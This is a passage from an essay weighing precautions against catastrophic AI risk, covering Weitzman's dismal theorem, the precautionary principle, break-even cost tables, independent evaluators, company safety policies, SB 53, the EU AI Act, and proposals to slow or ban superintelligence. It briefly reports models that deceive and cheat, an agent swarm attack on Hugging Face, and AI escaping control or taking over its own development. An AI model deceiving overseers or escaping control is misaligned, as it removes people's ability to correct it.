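Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Let *C* be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let *Y* be its logarithm. With risk aversion γ, the value of the extra unit is

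*C*^(−γ) = e^(−γ*Y*),

which grows without limit as people approach starvation. The amount they should give up is proportional to the average of this quantity over all possible futures.

If *Y* follows a bell curve with a known spread, the probability of worse futures falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises, so the average value is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, which gives the distribution fat tails. The probability of a terrible future then falls only as a power of *Y*, while e^(−γ*Y*) grows exponentially. The average is therefore infinite for any γ above zero and any finite amount of data.

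Taken literally, this means that people should sacrifice almost everything for the future. Weitzman avoids that conclusion by capping the loss at something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The best policy then depends mostly on the size of the cap, which nobody knows.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution is important but concludes that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. He sets them out in Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. The utility of consumption has to fall towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the tail has to be fat enough. In his simplified version, the probability of very low consumption *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, so a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is infinite only if

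γ ≥ *k* + 2.

The loss is therefore finite for any positive *k* when γ is 2, as in many of Jones's calculations, but infinite when γ is 3.5 and *k* is 1. A fat tail alone does not make the loss infinite in this version. In Weitzman's own version, which puts the fat tail on the *logarithm* of consumption, the loss becomes infinite under weaker conditions.

Nordhaus also thinks the first condition is absurd. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact is 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He adds that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another, however bad they are. The distributions of economic disasters in two historical databases also did not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply.

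Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. The most useful of those ideas for AI is that a small probability can't be dismissed just because it is imprecise. But the theorem adds little to the debate about extinction. In Jones's models, the loss from everyone dying is huge but finite, so he can multiply it by a probability in the usual way.

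### The precautionary principle

The strongest form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this would forbid everything, since doing nothing might cause serious harm too. He and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner have each defended a narrower version.

Gardiner uses maximin only under certain conditions, which he takes largely from the philosopher John Rawls. People lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger.

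AI seems to meet some of these conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has a reliable probability for it. But if they are right to call the danger speculative, it may not count as realistic. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Someone who expects AI mostly to make rich people richer might care little about the difference between 20 and 100 in the example, while a patient with a fatal disease would care a great deal. So Gardiner's principle gives stronger support to forgoing small benefits, such as a slightly better chatbot, than to forgoing large ones, such as a cure for ageing.

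The principle also can't help a government choose between building now and delaying, because maximin treats them as equal. One could add a rule that if two options have the same worst case, people should choose the one that makes it less likely. That requires knowing only that delay lowers the risk, which is much easier than estimating *p*. But if further research always lowers the risk, even slightly, the rule would recommend delaying for ever.

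Under Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle, governments should take special precautions against a catastrophe even if they can't assign it a reliable probability, but they should also consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. This is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that inaction is safe. But it leaves most of the decision open, since a government still has to compare the danger of AI with the danger of delaying it.

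Delay is dangerous if AI could have cured diseases or protected humanity from other catastrophes. Suppose a plague might kill everyone during the delay, or at any time if people never build AGI, and a successful AGI built now would stop it. The worst case is then 0 whether people build AGI now, delay it or never build it, so maximin no longer favours any of the three options.

Under minimax regret, adding the plague switches the choice from delay to building at once, however unlikely the plague is. If the plague comes and AGI would have worked, a government that delayed loses the full 100, which is more than the 90 it might regret from building now. The plague affects the expected-value rule much less. If it has a 1% chance of coming during the delay, the AGI risk at which delay becomes better than building now rises from 18% to about 20%.

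Gardiner would exclude the plague if it were not realistic, which is a reasonable answer. But deciding whether it is realistic requires judging its probability, which maximin and minimax regret were supposed to make unnecessary.

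## Which precautions the risk can justify, and what they cost

A government can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is, but a rough judgement is enough for many decisions. A precaution is worth its cost if

risk × share of the risk removed × loss > cost.

Suppose a measure costs $1,000 per person and removes a tenth of the risk that everyone dies. At $10 million a life, the value Jones uses, it breaks even at a risk of

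1,000 / (0.1 × 10,000,000) = 0.1%.

People should support this measure whether they put the risk at 1% or 20%. Delaying AI costs much more, and the amount depends on what AI would have done during the delay. The table assumes that every measure removes a tenth of the risk, and uses an average income of $85,000 and a death rate of 0.75% a year.

| Measure | Cost per person | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
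| Safety rules and research | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| One-year delay, if AI would make people 10% richer | $8,500 | 0.85% |
| The same delay, if AI would also prevent a tenth of deaths | $16,000 | 1.6% |
| The same delay, if AI would also prevent all deaths | $83,500 | 8.4% |

People at 1% and 20% therefore agree about the first two rows and disagree about the others.

Nobody has measured what share of the risk any of these measures would remove, and a measure's benefit depends as much on that share as on the size of the risk. If the $1,000 measure removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the risk would have to be 10% for it to break even. Cheap measures can also weaken the case for expensive ones. At a 10% risk, even the most expensive delay in the table is worthwhile, but it would not be if better testing had already halved the risk to 5%.

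### Watching the developers

One of the less burdensome proposals, made by Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is for every leading developer to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check how the company trains its models, and test the finished ones. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this and promised the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

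Amodei argues for evaluators because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $200 billion disaster by half a percentage point, so this argument doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction.

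That is roughly the price of a real contract. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* states that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The article also objects that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. An evaluator with such ties might still do honest work, but it could better reassure the public if someone other than the developer chose and paid it.

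Access is also a problem. The blogger thezvi thinks, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. The money is easy to justify, but evaluators who can't see how a company trains its models may reduce the risk very little.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline costs almost nothing, so it would be worth having even if the risk were tiny.

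### What companies promise

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks, had eight experts grade AI companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a C+. The institute concluded that no company had shown a credible plan to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity* (2025).

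Anthropic once made a stronger promise than most. In the first version of its safety policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to keep such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

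Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that what matters to the world is the total risk from all developers. On this reasoning, if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

Whether this is right depends on how the others react. Suppose five companies each contribute two percentage points to a total risk of 10%. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 8%. If the other four each take a quarter more risk to win its customers, the total returns to 10%. But if they each take a quarter less risk because their fastest rival has gone, the total falls to 6%. Anthropic expects something like the case where the others take more risk, but admits that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

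Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had arrived. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards, particularly protection against theft by the most capable governments.

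Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and a separate trust must both approve the report. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could greatly speed up AI research, but only if the company has a clear lead or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its own is safe.

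That leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The old promise limited the risk from Anthropic's own models, whatever anyone else did. The new one lets Anthropic accept a high risk if it thinks stopping would not help. Accepting that risk can be the correct decision on expected value, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

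On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and some people who want AI to advance faster, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The main charge, in the Center's *AISN #86*, is that Anthropic pursues self-improving AI more aggressively than anyone else while warning that it could escape human control. Anthropic's filing for investors had described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

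Amodei has answered similar criticism with a list of decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI had halted the rollout of one of its own models in September. So competing companies can stop briefly without a binding promise. Such a pause is easy to defend because, even if it delayed an end to all ordinary deaths by six weeks, it would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 0.09 percentage points to save lives on balance.

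### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws to define catastrophic risk from AI. The definition covers a single incident in which an advanced model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Large developers have to publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents to the state.

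Legislators could pass this law without relying on anyone's P(doom). The global catastrophe in the forecasting studies would kill more than 16 million times as many people as a disaster with 51 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think a disaster roughly as deadly as the smaller one, or a far costlier one, is more likely than not by 2050. The duties also add little work, since companies had already written similar documents voluntarily.

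The law's weakness is that it mostly requires companies to describe what they do. The largest fine for a violation is $1 million, while investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. He suspects that an unwilling company could easily game any required report.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It addresses "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law's accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Since August 2026, the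 European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

The United States took the most drastic legal measure so far without passing a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the department's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

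The letter mentioned the danger that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The government acted on the risk of misuse and did not rely on an argument about extinction. It withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026).

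The episode shows that a government can stop a model within hours. It also illustrates what Narayanan and Kapoor object to, since the public could not examine the reasons. A licensing law with published standards would be slower but easier to challenge in court. According to thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2*, Sriram Krishnan, then the departing White House adviser on AI, said Trump would never accept such a law. Krishnan feared that holding back models for several weeks would harm American innovation.

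Courts might also impose duties on AI companies. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, quoting the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI as evidence. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every safety rule. But liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more compensation than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

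### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

People who call a 10% risk intolerable often point to industries with much stricter limits. American aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. It estimated the existing risk at about one in 2,000 a year, so the limit is one in two million a year.

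Hubinger's estimate works out at about 1% a year, more than 20,000 times that limit. Lower estimates exceed it too. According to a Bloomberg column carried by Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 5% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gives 2.4%. Neither forecast specifies how fast AI will progress. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, an average person's yearly chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 140 times the nuclear limit on the expert's forecast and at least 65 times on the superforecaster's.

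The comparison is a good reason to ask why AI should be exempt, but the limit is hard to apply to it. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate how often several will fail together. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so a developer could meet a numerical limit only by making up the risk estimate.

Like Price's comparison with airliners, the nuclear limit leaves out the benefits, which is reasonable when there are other ways to make electricity. Suppose an AI system would halve the world's death rate, from 0.75% to 0.375% a year, but carried a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing everyone. It would fail the nuclear test even though, for each person, the gain would be 3,750 times the risk. Strict limits on nuclear power can also cause deaths, because a country that turns down reactors and burns more coal will lose people to air pollution.

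In another respect, the nuclear limit is too lenient for AI. It protects individuals living near a plant, and after an accident the survivors can close the other reactors. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths should want a lower risk limit for AI than for a reactor with equal benefits.

### Slowing down

In his September essay, Amodei goes beyond evaluators and asks the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In 2023 he thought this made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Studying alignment in 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. His argument depends on the share of the risk that a delay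 would remove, and it doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk itself.

Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Altman had already said in July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up (AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026)). But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that the company was pursuing self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*.

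*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for a law, including speed limits that would prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. thezvi complains that this leaves unclear whether Amodei would want a pause that bound everyone, including China. The complaint is fair, because a worldwide pause would resolve Amodei's objection if he is mainly worried about China, but not if he mainly wants the benefits soon.

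The median expert on the panel put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, or 2% if progress is slow. Forecasters on both sides told the Forecasting Research Institute that fast progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. If slowing down avoided those three percentage points of risk, it might be worth up to roughly $300,000 per person if the catastrophe killed everyone, or $30,000 if it killed a tenth.

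A delay of a year or two would probably achieve much less. Risk is lower in the slow scenario partly because the AI is weaker, which also makes its benefits smaller. If a two-year slowdown achieved a tenth of the reduction in risk, it would be worth between $3,000 and $30,000. The table's middle estimate of the cost of a two-year delay is $32,000, though slowing down would cost less than stopping. On these assumptions, whether a slowdown is worthwhile is a close call for people who share the median expert's view, but it is clearly worthwhile for people who put the risk at 20%.

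### Stopping

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The statement mentions extinction, lost jobs and lost freedom, but gives no probability for any of them. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

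Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts the world's powerful AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest a very low threshold of about eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want governments to be ready to use force against a country that secretly builds a dangerous system. Such a treaty is easy to justify for someone who considers catastrophe almost certain. Cutting a 95% risk by even a tenth is worth $950,000 per person, or about 11 years' income.

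The decision is much harder at lower risks. Eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person. If superintelligence would have made people 10% richer for the next 40 years, a permanent ban would cost them about $340,000 each, before counting any medical progress. The ban would break even at a risk of 3.4%, or higher if it only partly worked. But it would leave present systems in use, so people would keep some of the benefits.

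Using force to uphold a ban could also start a war, and the expected deaths should be counted against the ban. If enforcement carried a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, the expected deaths alone would offset a reduction of 0.12 percentage points in the risk of extinction.

### What caution can cost

Apart from the loss of lives that earlier medicine would have saved, the most common objection to precautions is that careful developers will lose ground to careless ones. In his interview with Gilson, Jones called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

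An agreement can solve that problem, but the governments that would have to make one have shown little interest. Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Center for AI Safety argues that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they often copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. That is plausible while Chinese companies are behind, but it wouldn't be if they caught up.

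Precautions can also concentrate power. Amodei wants the US government to consider exempting AI companies from competition law so that they can agree on safety standards. The American Conservative warns of a cartel, because established companies can afford rules that would ruin a newcomer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader set the pace for everyone. Both are good arguments for having public officials set the limits, but weaker ones for having no limits. Legislators could exempt small developers, as Anthropic itself recommends, since the models that worry people most cost far more to build than a small company can spend.

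Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, including military AI that helps to kill people now (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026)). Independent testing and incident reports would help with both kinds of danger, but a ban on superintelligence would not address weapons that armies already have.

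Finally, restrictions can outlast the reasons for them. The June order lasted only 18 days, but it had angered a large company and its customers. There would be less pressure to lift a ban that kept a medicine from being invented, because few people would notice what they were missing. Legislators could make the ban lapse after two years unless they renew it, but that would not prevent the sudden burst of progress that Bostrom fears when a ban ends.
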